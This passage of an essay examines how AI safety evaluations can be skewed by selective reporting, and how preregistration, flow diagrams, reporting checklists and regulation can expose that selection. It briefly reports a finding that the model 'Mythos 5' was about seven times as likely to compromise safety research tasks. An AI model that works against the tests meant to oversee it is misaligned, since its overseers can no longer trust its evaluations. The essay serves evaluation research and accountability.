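| Successful manipulations | 23 | 44 |
| Blocked on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval for the share blocked | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Share of all usable results that reached the threshold | 12% | 24% |

Most of these comparisons used models that had already been released, but Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol for a new model. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Of the seven manipulations that had worked on the previous model, GPT-5.4, six failed on Grok. GPT-5.4 had come out shortly before registration and was not on the plan's list of earlier models, a departure that the paper discloses. Using GPT-5.4 did not improve the result, since the protocol blocked all five manipulations when GPT-5.3 was used for the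 comparison instead.

The food-diary figures are weaker evidence than they look. A model that chose between the days by tossing a coin would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. Only two of the 44 manipulations reached 59%, the level needed for significance in a standard one-sided test on 100 pairs. A configuration that succeeded on one model succeeded on the next 27% of the time, hardly more than the 24% for all configurations. Much of what the protocol blocked in this task was probably luck. The peer-review results are stronger evidence for the protocol, because manipulations there recurred more often (26% of the time, against 12% for all configurations) and the protocol still stopped most of them.

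The protocol still blocked at least 60% of manipulations by a hypothetical cheat who registers whichever configuration has worked best so far. With models from a single company it blocked at least half, though the numbers were small. It also did not seem to hide real effects. When the researchers altered the diary data to contain a real difference, a run with the next model detected it about as often as a repeat run with the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

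Using a newer model without registering anything would not have given the same protection. Four of the six models released after registration could still be manipulated by at least one of the 11 configurations, and a researcher free to try them all would have found one that worked.

### Registering before the checkpoint exists

A developer testing its own model can register the evaluation while the model is still in training, before the checkpoint (saved version) it will release exists. The plan then needs a rule for identifying that checkpoint, such as the first one the training team submits for release approval. Otherwise the developer could test 30 checkpoints and declare the best one to be the candidate. The plan should also require a new test after any later change to the model or its safeguards. Outsiders cannot see when a checkpoint was made, so an independent body would have to hold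 the request pool and record when it received the model.

This would probably block fewer than three-quarters of manipulations in safety tests. In the labelling study, the model was the measuring instrument, and the manipulations exploited quirks of one model that the next often lacked. The choices that make a model look safe are often cruder, such as blunt requests, weak attacks and a grader that overlooks harmful answers, and they would probably make the next model look safe too. Successive checkpoints from one developer also resemble each other far more than Grok resembles GPT, and the developer can train the next one to do well on the registered test.

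A change in the result is also harder to interpret in a safety evaluation. If a refusal test finds 1% failures in one model and 4% in the next, the second model may really be less safe. By contrast, the share of reviews from 2020 that were written by AI does not depend on which model classifies them, so if two models give different shares, at least one of them is wrong.

The protocol is better suited to the grader. A tester could register the requests, the definition of harm and the grading instructions, then grade with the first eligible model released afterwards. The tester could not have searched for instructions that make that grader lenient, although somebody would still have to check its judgments against human labels. Thomas and colleagues suggest that journals and conferences encourage registration for any work that uses a language model as a judge.

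### A registered trial with 153 novices

The closest thing to a clinical trial in AI safety is an experiment that Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports how 153 people with little laboratory experience tried to complete five biology tasks over eight weeks. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI models ran without their safety classifiers. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

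The researchers registered the trial before participants began. The primary outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

| Result | Status | With AI | Internet only | p-value or interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | Primary outcome | 5.2% | 6.6% | p = 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task | Secondary outcome | 68.8% | 55.3% | p = 0.059 |
| The same, among regular attenders | Planned supporting analysis | 79.7% | 62.5% | p = 0.025 |
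| Success on a "typical" task | Post-hoc estimate | 1.42 times as likely | | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Without a registered plan, a reader could not tell which row the trial was designed to measure. Someone worried about AI could emphasize the third row, and a developer could emphasize the first. The registration shows that the researchers did not choose the primary outcome, the comparison of 5.2% with 6.6%, for its result.

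The result is still weak evidence of safety, because registration guards against selective reporting but doesn't ensure that a test can detect an effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but only nine people did across both groups. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

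The cell culture result needs more caution than its p-value suggests, because it was the most favourable of four secondary outcomes. Multiplying by four, as a Bonferroni correction does, turns 0.059 into 0.24 and 0.025 into 0.10. The researchers made no correction, on the ground that each task tests a distinct skill. That is reasonable for someone who cared about cell culture from the start, but a reader whose attention went to it because of the result needs the correction. The paper's discussion says that AI access "did improve" performance on this task, which is firmer than the planned comparison of all participants supports. (A planned exploratory analysis also found that the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.)

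The researchers built the statistical model behind the 1.4-fold estimate after low completion rates had left the planned tests with little power. The model pools all five tasks, so it uses far more of the data, and alternative models produced broadly similar estimates. But the interval runs from a reduction of about a quarter to an increase of more than two and a half times. The estimate is a good basis for designing the next trial, but it is too imprecise to support a claim that AI does or doesn't help novices.

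The researchers also changed two parts of their plan. Few people finished, so they replaced the registered statistical test with one suited to small counts. They lowered the success threshold for the virus task fivefold because they had supplied too little material for participants to reach the original. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, so they could not know which group the changes would favour. They registered their detailed analysis plan after the trial had started, but also before this unblinding. Safety testers who compare two models could similarly have a colleague replace the models' names with codes, then settle disputed grades and exclusions before finding out which model benefits.

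### Explore first, then confirm

A red team can preregister how it will measure attacks once it has found them, even though, as red-teamers often object, nobody can script the search for unknown weaknesses. The team might spend two weeks trying anything it likes, pick the three most promising attacks, and register a plan to run each on 300 fresh requests. Those runs would measure how often the three attacks work, but would reveal little about attacks the team didn't think of.

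Testers of dangerous capabilities already use a version of preregistration by deciding in advance what an evaluator may do about a disappointing run. METR tells evaluators to improve the model's performance on a set of development tasks before running the test tasks. If the model then fails a test task for a spurious reason, the evaluator may fix the problem or count the run as a success. Failures that reflect the model's real limits still count as failures.

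NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends three separate sets of test items: a few for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It calls tuning on the items used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The guidance covers automated capability tests and excludes red teaming and refusal tests, where its proportions would work badly. A list of 500 harmful requests would leave 100 to 150 for the final test, and even if the model failed on none of them, that would only show that its failure rate is below 2% or 3%. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a refusal test should probably reverse them.

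### Keeping the plan secret until afterwards

If a public plan lists the test requests, a developer can train the model to refuse them. A list of the most worrying biological questions could also help an attacker. Carro and colleagues therefore allow testers to register a plan privately and share it only with a trusted third party or review board.

The tester can also publish a hash of the plan on the day of registration and the plan itself after the test. A hash is a short code computed from a file of any length. Anyone who has the file can recompute the code, any change to the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly work out the file from the code. Adding random characters to the plan before hashing it stops outsiders from guessing its contents and checking their guesses against the code. Most of the plan, including the sample size, pass threshold and exclusions, reveals nothing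 dangerous, so the tester can publish it openly and hash only the requests.

A hash can show that a plan existed on a given date, but not that it was the only plan. A tester could hash 20 plans and reveal only the one that turned out best. Thomas and colleagues discuss the same trick with private registrations. They note that AsPredicted, a registration website, blocks near-duplicate plans, and that the Open Science Framework makes every plan public after an embargo. Hashed safety plans would need a similar rule, requiring testers to number each plan and reveal all of them by a fixed date.

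### Short deadlines and vague plans

Developers may have only days between finishing a model and releasing it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol is poorly suited to very short timelines, pure exploration and routine tests whose methods are already settled. But a developer usually runs similar tests on every release and could reuse most of a plan. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), its teams design, review and approve their experiments before they get access to a model, partly so that less work remains when time is short. They also draft the report in advance, including the headline statements they expect to make.

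AISI calls its plan a preregistration, but the plan leaves out the final prompts, setup and sampling settings because the team can't know how to get the best performance from a model before trying it. These choices can change a failure rate severalfold. AISI limits the risk of making them late by using separate tasks for tuning and testing. It says the plan is meant to give its own teams clarity, reduce work during testing and allow time for review. It does not list letting outsiders compare the result with the plan as a purpose.

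A plan that consists only of "we will test refusals with standard benchmarks and an automated grader" would permit almost any result. Researchers can check a plan by asking whether two strangers, given the plan and the raw outputs, would have to reach the same verdict. Some researchers go further and want the registered plan to include the analysis code.

### Does registration make severity easier to judge?

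The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that preregistration lets others evaluate how severe a test was. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, agrees, under Mayo's definition of severity, when the plan is well specified and the researcher treats it as fixed. They disagree about two other cases.

Karl Popper considered a test severe if the observed result is much more probable given the hypothesis and background knowledge than given background knowledge alone. That ratio is the same whether the result was the only one or the best of 20, so preregistering a plan does not affect severity. Popper relied on other scientists to challenge a biased researcher's claims. This works slowly at best for safety evaluations, because outsiders may be unable to repeat the test and the developer may release the model before they try. A regulator who must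 decide before outsiders have checked the result needs to know whether the developer selected it from several, which Popper's measure does not take into account.

Rubin's other case, in which researchers may deviate from their plan, is more troublesome. Many supporters of preregistration call it "a plan, not a prison" and allow deviations for good reasons, such as replacing a statistical test whose assumptions fail. But Mayo's severity depends on how a procedure would perform over many repetitions. Rubin argues that if the procedure allows unforeseen changes, nobody can say how many different tests those repetitions would include, so nobody can calculate the error rate. This would apply even to a study that followed its plan exactly. In the surveys Rubin cites, around three-quarters of registered studies had at least one deviation.

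Mayo would probably answer that only the procedure actually followed counts, as she did about researchers who might have been tempted to continue. A safety tester can also avoid much of the problem by listing the permitted changes in advance. If a plan allows either of two graders, and the test has a 5% chance of a false pass with each, the whole procedure has at most a 10% chance of one. The error rate becomes unknowable only when the list is open-ended. If the tester makes a change that nobody foresaw, they can report the result with and without it.

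Rubin also concedes that fixed plans can work in industrial quality control, where people understand the test well and know the consequences of each kind of mistake. A refusal test with 860 random requests and a fixed pass threshold is more like inspecting a factory's output than running a psychology experiment, but red-teaming an unfamiliar model is not.

Rubin warns that registration can make researchers cling to a poor method. If someone publishes a powerful new jailbreak a week after a developer registers a weaker one, the developer should run both. The plan still determines which result is the primary outcome, but it does not justify ignoring the other.

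### Registries and current practice

A registry could show how many evaluations were started and how each was planned. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* discusses linking a registry to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result. Researchers could then avoid repeating each other's failed experiments, and people forecasting how AI systems will behave would also have the negative results.

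The post's overall view is sceptical. Reviewing submissions would take time from people with more valuable work to do, and a failed experiment teaches little if the researchers were incompetent. Companies would keep some work private. Leaving out dangerous topics could create conspicuous gaps that point novices towards them, and a registered study that never appears could also reveal information. The post instead suggests cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from well-known researchers.

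Many of those costs come from trying to cover a whole research field. A registry limited to the evaluations that developers cite when they release a model would be much smaller, and its entries could consist mostly of hashes, dates and outcomes. It would also address a gap in reporting. Carro and colleagues found that recent system cards from some of the largest developers gave very little information about why they included certain tests or whether the model had taken others. Carro and colleagues say that their own protocol will need a repository of plans and results, but do not say who should run it.

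Government institutes have adopted parts of the practice. NAAIMES, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, calls preregistration best practice in a glossary entry that closely follows AISI's description of its own procedure. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also recommends running a pilot study, identifying the type of analysis, and sharing negative as well as positive results within the institute. Developers have at least supported registered work by others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the Active Site trial, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped design and run it.

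## What a published evaluation should report

Readers can compare an evaluation with its registered plan only if the developer publishes enough about what happened. Some developers publish no safety results for a model. Others report only some of their tests, or give a score without the conditions that produced it. Readers usually can't tell why this information is missing. The developer may have hidden a bad result, but it may also have run no test, run out of time, or kept a good result private.

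### What current reports leave out

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to a Reuters story relayed by China Economic Review (*Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). It could match a published safety result to the specific model for 31 of them, and only nine of those had the result at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, which leaves 13 that apparently had some disclosure but no matching result. The count weights minor and flagship releases equally, and it starts before system cards were common anywhere.

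The companies may also have tested models privately, and outsiders tested some. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes work by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, which released evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. CAICT has found high risks in Chinese models but has published most of the results without naming the models. Anonymous results can show how common a flaw is, but they don't help anyone decide whether to use a particular model.

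Other developers publish a report but leave out a test that readers might expect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found major gaps in what xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud disclosed about their risk assessments. It also criticised one of its three top-rated companies for running no human uplift trial in its latest round of risk assessment. Such a trial, like Active Site's, measures whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Outside readers can notice when a familiar test disappears from successive reports, but they can't detect a test that a company ran and never mentioned.

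Missing conditions are easy to overlook because the report still contains a score. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared each test with STREAM, a reporting checklist that all three researchers had helped to write. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. Individual tests met fewer criteria, even counting those partly met: 11 of the 20 that applied for one o3 test, 8 of 22 for another, and 5 of 19 for the best-documented Gemini tests.

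Reed and colleagues assessed three of the most detailed reports available. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the specific results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before settling the scores. Most other reports at the time were probably less detailed, though they had the impression that reporting had been improving in this respect.

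The choice of test format can hide an improvement in a dangerous capability. In the Virology Capabilities Test, created by the research group SecureBio, models must find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder one only after the o3 report came out. But readers of that report had no warning that the easier format might have reached its ceiling.

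Leaving out a comparison can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the rest. (The comparison is inexact for the virology test, because the experts had taken the harder version.)

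In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked a database of 101,955 results on 5,816 models for missing test settings. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the database lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or maximum answer length. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none. The database draws partly on leaderboards and standard file formats, so it may miss settings that a developer described only in prose.

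Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases (94 of 181). Some of those gaps may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for sampling error. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, its scores on two random sets of 100 questions will differ by more than five points about a third of the time.

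A developer can also publish a bad result and play it down, as some drug companies did in the abstracts of antidepressant trials. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, made this complaint in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test it. Anthropic included the finding in its system card, but the researchers thought the headline above it was too reassuring. A sevenfold rise could be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, so a summary should give both rates.

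The same researchers criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about test material that had leaked into the training data, and for publishing benchmark results that outsiders cannot reproduce. They found similar reproducibility problems at OpenAI and Google, and comparable declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. They rated Anthropic above both competitors for its comparisons with other models and, despite the missing details, for its disclosure of leaked test material.

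### What the reporting standards cover

Several groups have drawn up standards for evaluation reports. One of these, STREAM, has 28 items and applies to chemical and biological benchmarks. It covers the threat a test addresses, how testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's best performance, and how the score compares with a human baseline. It also covers interpretation, including how much time the developer allowed for studying the results before release and whether anyone seriously disagreed about them.

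*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the people who do the testing. Its checklist covers who the auditors are, who chose and paid them, and how much time and access they had. The researchers found that only three of 20 reports published between 2023 and 2025 described how the developer chose its auditors, what conflicts of interest they had, or what contracts they worked under. Even those three mostly did so for the people who supplied human baselines. Only seven of the 20 described the auditors' access and resources.

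Staufer and colleagues worry about "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for an auditor who will give a favourable report. This is another way to pick the best of several results. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of getting a clean report from any one auditor. If the developer quietly hires three auditors who work independently and publishes only the best report, the chance that the published report is clean rises to 49%.

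Evaluation Cards, a separate project from the similarly named *EvalCards*, is an online system that gathers published information automatically. Reuel and colleagues built it this way because evaluators have seldom filled in long forms voluntarily. This limits it to what is likely to appear in published documents, so it leaves pilot runs and commitments made before testing to other records, such as preregistrations. It has a field for a preregistration link, but the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the database.

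The NAAIMES network of government institutes has published broader guidance through its Canadian member. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits on interpretation and any conflicts of interest. It also asks them to give a confidence interval with almost every score. If a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, for example, the 95% interval is 74% to 89%, so the model may be no worse than one that gets 87.

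The table compares these standards on the items a reader needs in order to judge selection.

| Item | STREAM | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards | Network guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests run | Number of runs of each reported test | No item | Left to other records | No item |
| Variants tried | Results under alternative conditions | Tools and prompting used | Flags scores that differ between setups | Settings used |
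| Plan made in advance | Whether the developer preregistered the conditions that would refute its conclusions | No item | Link to a preregistration | No item |
| Stopping rule | No item | No item | Left to other records | No item |
| Results not reported | No item | Nearest items are exclusions from scope and whether resources covered all planned work | Flags missing details of published results | No item |

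Most of these items help readers understand a single test, but much of the selection happens between tests. The developer in the earlier example, which ran ten suites on an unsafe system and published only the two clean ones, could complete every STREAM item for both without mentioning the other eight. A developer could close most of this gap by adding four facts to any of these forms: how many evaluations it started on the model, how many configurations it tried in each, why testing stopped, and which results it left out.

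### A flow diagram for evaluations

The CONSORT flow diagram accounts for every patient in a clinical trial, and a developer could account for every evaluation in the same way. Suppose a developer plans 30 evaluations of a new model, each with a pass threshold fixed in advance.

| Stage | Evaluations | Passes | Fails | Reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 30 | | | |
| Not run | 4 | | | Two for lack of time, two because the software wasn't ready |
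| Run | 26 | 19 | 7 | |
| Invalidated | 5 | 1 | 4 | Three had broken tools, two had a faulty grader |
| Repeated on new prompts | 5 | 4 | 1 | |
| Valid results | 26 | 22 | 4 | |
| Left out of the system card | 6 | 3 | 3 | Two were hazardous and went to a regulator, four duplicated other tests |
| Reported | 20 | 19 | 1 | |

Someone who sees only the system card learns that the model passed 19 of 20 evaluations, or 95%. But it passed 85% of all evaluations with valid results, and 73% on the first run. Each reason in the last column could be sound, and the developer may have falsified nothing, but the diagram lets readers see what to ask about.

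The developer invalidated four of the seven fails but only one of the 19 passes. If it had picked five of the 26 runs at random, the chance of picking at least four fails would have been about 1%. The faults may have caused the fails, for example if a faulty grader flagged harmless answers. Broken tools are a less convincing explanation if the runs tested for dangerous capabilities, because they usually make a model look less capable, which produces a pass. The testers may also have looked harder for faults when they disliked the result.

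That habit raises the false-pass probability even if every fault is real. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing a test, and half of all runs have some fault that would justify a repeat. If the testers check only the fails and repeat the faulty ones once, the system's chance of passing rises to

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.28.

If they check passing runs just as carefully, it stays at 0.2, as long as the faults are unrelated to the results. The plan should therefore list the faults that invalidate a run, and someone who doesn't know the run's result should look for them.

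The six unreported evaluations also deserve attention, because the model failed three of them. A developer can't publish a hazardous test in full, but it can usually say that the model failed one. If four tests duplicated others, the developer should explain why it kept the ones it did. Without that explanation, readers can't rule out that it ran pairs of similar tests and kept the better result from each.

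Each reported test also needs a smaller version of the diagram for its individual attempts, because lost answers can distort a failure rate just as unreadable verdicts can. Timeouts deserve particular attention because harmful answers may be more likely to time out than refusals, which are usually shorter.

Whenever the developer changes the model or its safeguards, it has to start a new diagram and keep the earlier version's results alongside. The diagram suits exploratory red teaming less well, because nobody can list the attempts in advance, but a team can still report how many sessions it started, abandoned and completed. The diagram also depends on the developer filling in the first row honestly, since it could run 50 evaluations privately and then list as planned only the 30 that went well.

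### Results with and without safeguards

A developer can test a model as users will receive it, with its refusal training and filters, or test a version that does not refuse. The score can depend on which version is tested. Suppose a model scores 4% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge with its safeguards on. If it would score 6% without them, it contains little dangerous knowledge, and the safeguards hardly matter. If it would score 60%, the developer's case for releasing it depends almost entirely on the safeguards. A reader who sees only the 4% can't tell which of these is true.

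*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains why FAR.AI wants companies to report both results. Each combination of the two results calls for a different decision.

| | Model reliably refuses | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Little dangerous capability without safeguards** | Low risk, even if someone removes the safeguards | Possibly safe now, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
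| **Dangerous capability without safeguards** | Possibly safe behind a controlled service, but not as a download | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o showed both high dangerous capability and high compliance with harmful requests in FAR.AI's own tests.

The argument for also reporting results without safeguards is strongest when users can remove them. Bowen and colleagues point out that Google reported dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, while letting customers fine-tune the model on data of their choice. Customers could train away the refusals and end up with a model that the published results didn't cover. The same is true of any model that people can download and modify.

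In early 2025 few companies published results both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues praised OpenAI for doing so with o1. Anthropic reported whether a "low-refusal" version had crossed certain thresholds, but gave no results with safeguards on. For chemical and biological risks, Meta published only one sentence, saying it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users of Llama 3.1 405B could do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged Google DeepMind to publish results for models without guardrails.

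Developers also need to report how often the supposedly unrestricted version of a model still refuses. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta's cybersecurity tests "without guardrails" still produced refusals, and that Anthropic had not defined "low-refusal". Refusals lower the score, as other kinds of weak elicitation do. Some models never had a version without safeguards because the developer trained them to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so the developer has to build one for the test.

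Neither result gives a firm upper limit on risk. Better elicitation might raise the score measured without safeguards, and a new jailbreak might defeat safeguards that held during testing. Bowen and colleagues describe a model with little dangerous capability and strong refusals as probably safe to release, even as a download, but that conclusion depends on how well the evaluators tested for the capability.

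### What the law requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, when they release such a model or a substantially modified version. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include in the report summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using the models internally.

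The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and document the work. The code of practice of July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers who sign it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models, with all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's large-scale ("systemic") risks. The report must explain how the developer ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities, and compare the risks with safeguards in place against those of the model at its most capable. Bowen and colleagues had welcomed a similar comparison in the code's second draft but were unsure whether it would be kept.

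The public is entitled to much less. The code asks developers to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets them remove commercially sensitive details. In California, the public sees the developer's summary of assessments that the developer designed.

The European duty to submit all relevant results comes closest to preventing selective reporting, although the developer first decides which results are relevant. Signatories must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official can use these to see what a test was like, but not to tell how often the model failed. If a model fails on 10% of requests, five random samples will include a failure only 41% of the time.

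Neither SB 53 nor the code specifically requires developers to state how many configurations they tried or why they stopped, but SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A report that accurately describes every test it mentions but omits failures might break that rule, depending on what it claims and which failures it omits.

### Objections to fuller reporting

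Some results are dangerous to publish. A list of successful jailbreaks can be used to attack the model, and a biological test may contain the dangerous knowledge it tests for. Under the Canadian guidance, the public gets enough detail to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes get more under suitable controls, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix the problem.

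Very little of the information about selection is hazardous, however. Disclosing that a developer ran 26 evaluations, invalidated five and stopped on a fixed date would not help anyone build a weapon. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question from each test, with sensitive details such as the name of a pathogen removed. OpenAI had done this in an earlier biological study.

Commercial secrecy is a better reason for withholding elicitation methods, because the techniques that get the best performance from a model in a test may also be valuable in a product. Reed and colleagues propose that developers show the full details to an independent party, who can then state publicly whether the testers followed good practice. SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for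 five years. A developer could voluntarily do the same for results by marking where it has removed one, so that readers at least know it exists.

A flow diagram would tell readers more about selection than another ten pages of scores. It takes half a page, so it would add little length if the objection is that system cards are already long and that adding to them will bury the important parts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that by mid-2025 Anthropic had published a 29-page alignment assessment and a 25-page report on safeguards for Claude Opus 4, while another developer's 22-page technical report contained nothing on safety evaluations. The 22-page report is plainly inadequate, but length doesn't guarantee clarity. Reed and colleagues found that Anthropic's material on Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological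 weapons but gave no examples, so readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

Longer forms also take time from testers who may have only days. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the burden could be heavy for small organisations, and the Canadian guidance says expectations should depend on how much harm the system could do. Recording selection takes little effort if testers log each evaluation as they start it. Reconstructing the log after release is much harder, and people may remember the successful runs better.

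The most serious objection is that people may mistake a complete form for a good test. A developer could send 50 weak requests to a model, document every setting and fill in every box. Reuel and colleagues say their completeness score measures whether documentation is adequate, not whether the evaluation was rigorous. Staufer and colleagues likewise gave full marks for review to any report that said there was no review process and explained why. Ranking developers by completeness would encourage them to fill in boxes, and the Canadian guidance warns that rigid templates invite this kind of gaming.

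Forms could reduce the danger by asking for evidence that the test was severe, as well as a description of the method. The Future of Life Institute made a related request in summer 2025, asking Anthropic to explain why and how each evaluation bears on a particular risk. The most useful entry would be the result of a positive control, which is how often the same procedure caught a model known to have the flaw. The developer that used 50 weak requests would have to report that its test had caught few such models, or leave the entry blank.

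## Checking a published result from outside

A reader who has only the published document can't find out how many times a developer ran a test before getting a pass. But they can work out how many unreported attempts would make the pass worthless, and then judge whether the developer could easily have made that many.

### Reading the document

Suppose a system card states that a model "passed our biological safety evaluation, with no harmful answers to 300 requests". The reader should first restate this as a testable claim. At most, 300 harmless answers can support the claim that the model gives harmful help on fewer than 1% of requests like these, in the configuration tested.

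The next step is to list the choices the developer had and mark the ones the card reports. The card might leave out the wording of the requests, the system prompt and the grader. If there were three sensible wordings, two system prompts and two graders, the developer could have tried 12 configurations and truthfully published the same sentence about any of them.

The reader should then compare the card with those for the developer's earlier models and look for tests that the new card leaves out. The developer may have a good reason for leaving out an old test, for instance that every recent model gets nearly full marks on it. A missing test deserves more suspicion if the previous model only just passed it.

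Thresholds can also change between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes thresholds easier to compare than most reports do because it lists changes since the previous one, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. When a threshold has changed, the reader should also check the result against the old threshold.

### How many hidden attempts would it take?

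The last step takes some arithmetic. Suppose that a safe system passes a test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.05. (The 300-request test fits these figures if an unsafe system fails on 1% of requests and a safe one on about one in 2,850.) If the developer planned one attempt at the test and made only that one, a pass is 18 times as probable from a safe system as from an unsafe one. If the developer made k independent attempts and reported the best, the best-of-k formula applies to both systems, and the ratio becomes

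(1 − 0.1^k) / (1 − 0.95^k).

| Attempts at the whole test | Chance that an unsafe system yields a pass | How strongly the pass favours safety | Probability of safety, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 4.4 to 1 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 14 | 0.51 | 2.0 to 1 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.64 | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |

A safe system nearly always passes a single attempt, so extra attempts mostly raise an unsafe system's chance of passing at least once. If an unsafe system passes each attempt with a small probability b, it is more likely than not to have passed at least once after about 0.69/b attempts. That is 14 attempts when b is 0.05 and 139 when b is 0.005.

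Whether fourteen attempts is a lot depends on how long each one takes. Fourteen runs of the 300-request test come to 4,200 requests, which a program can send and grade in an afternoon. Fourteen repeats of Trajectory Labs' 74-hour search for exploits would take more than 1,000 hours of testing. It is therefore reasonable to worry about hidden repeats of a quick automated test, but far-fetched when the test is a search that long.

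Even a mild suspicion of selective reporting should lower a reader's confidence in a result. If the reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the developer ran the test once and a 10% chance that it reported the best of twenty attempts, the pass favours safety by about 8 to 1, less than half the original figure.

These numbers are based on the assumptions that the attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of passing, and that the developer would have been equally willing to keep trying with a safe system. If attempts always give the same result, the ratio stays at 18 however many there are. Changing only the seed on a fixed set of prompts can come close to this. A single lenient configuration lowers the ratio far more than the table suggests. If the developer's second attempt uses a grader so weak that an unsafe system passes 80% of the time, the chance of at least one pass is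 0.81 and the ratio falls to about 1.2. It would take more than 30 ordinary repeats to lower the ratio that far.

The calculation cannot show that any selection took place, because the number of hidden attempts is an assumption. A developer who ran the test once can publish the same sentence as one who ran it twenty times. Even if five hidden attempts would undermine a pass, the developer may have reported it honestly.

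A long run of passes is slightly more informative. If a safe system has a 0.9 probability of passing each test, it should pass 40 independent tests in a row only 1.5% of the time, so a card with 40 passes and no failures may be missing some results. But the tests may instead have been easier than the reader assumed, or their results may have been strongly correlated. A reader can't tell which explanation is right from the card alone.

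### What an outsider can check with access

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs of every run | Dropped runs, repeated tests, late changes of grader | Runs that nobody logged |
| Rerun a random sample of tests | Passes that were due to luck | A weak attack or lenient grader, which the rerun repeats |
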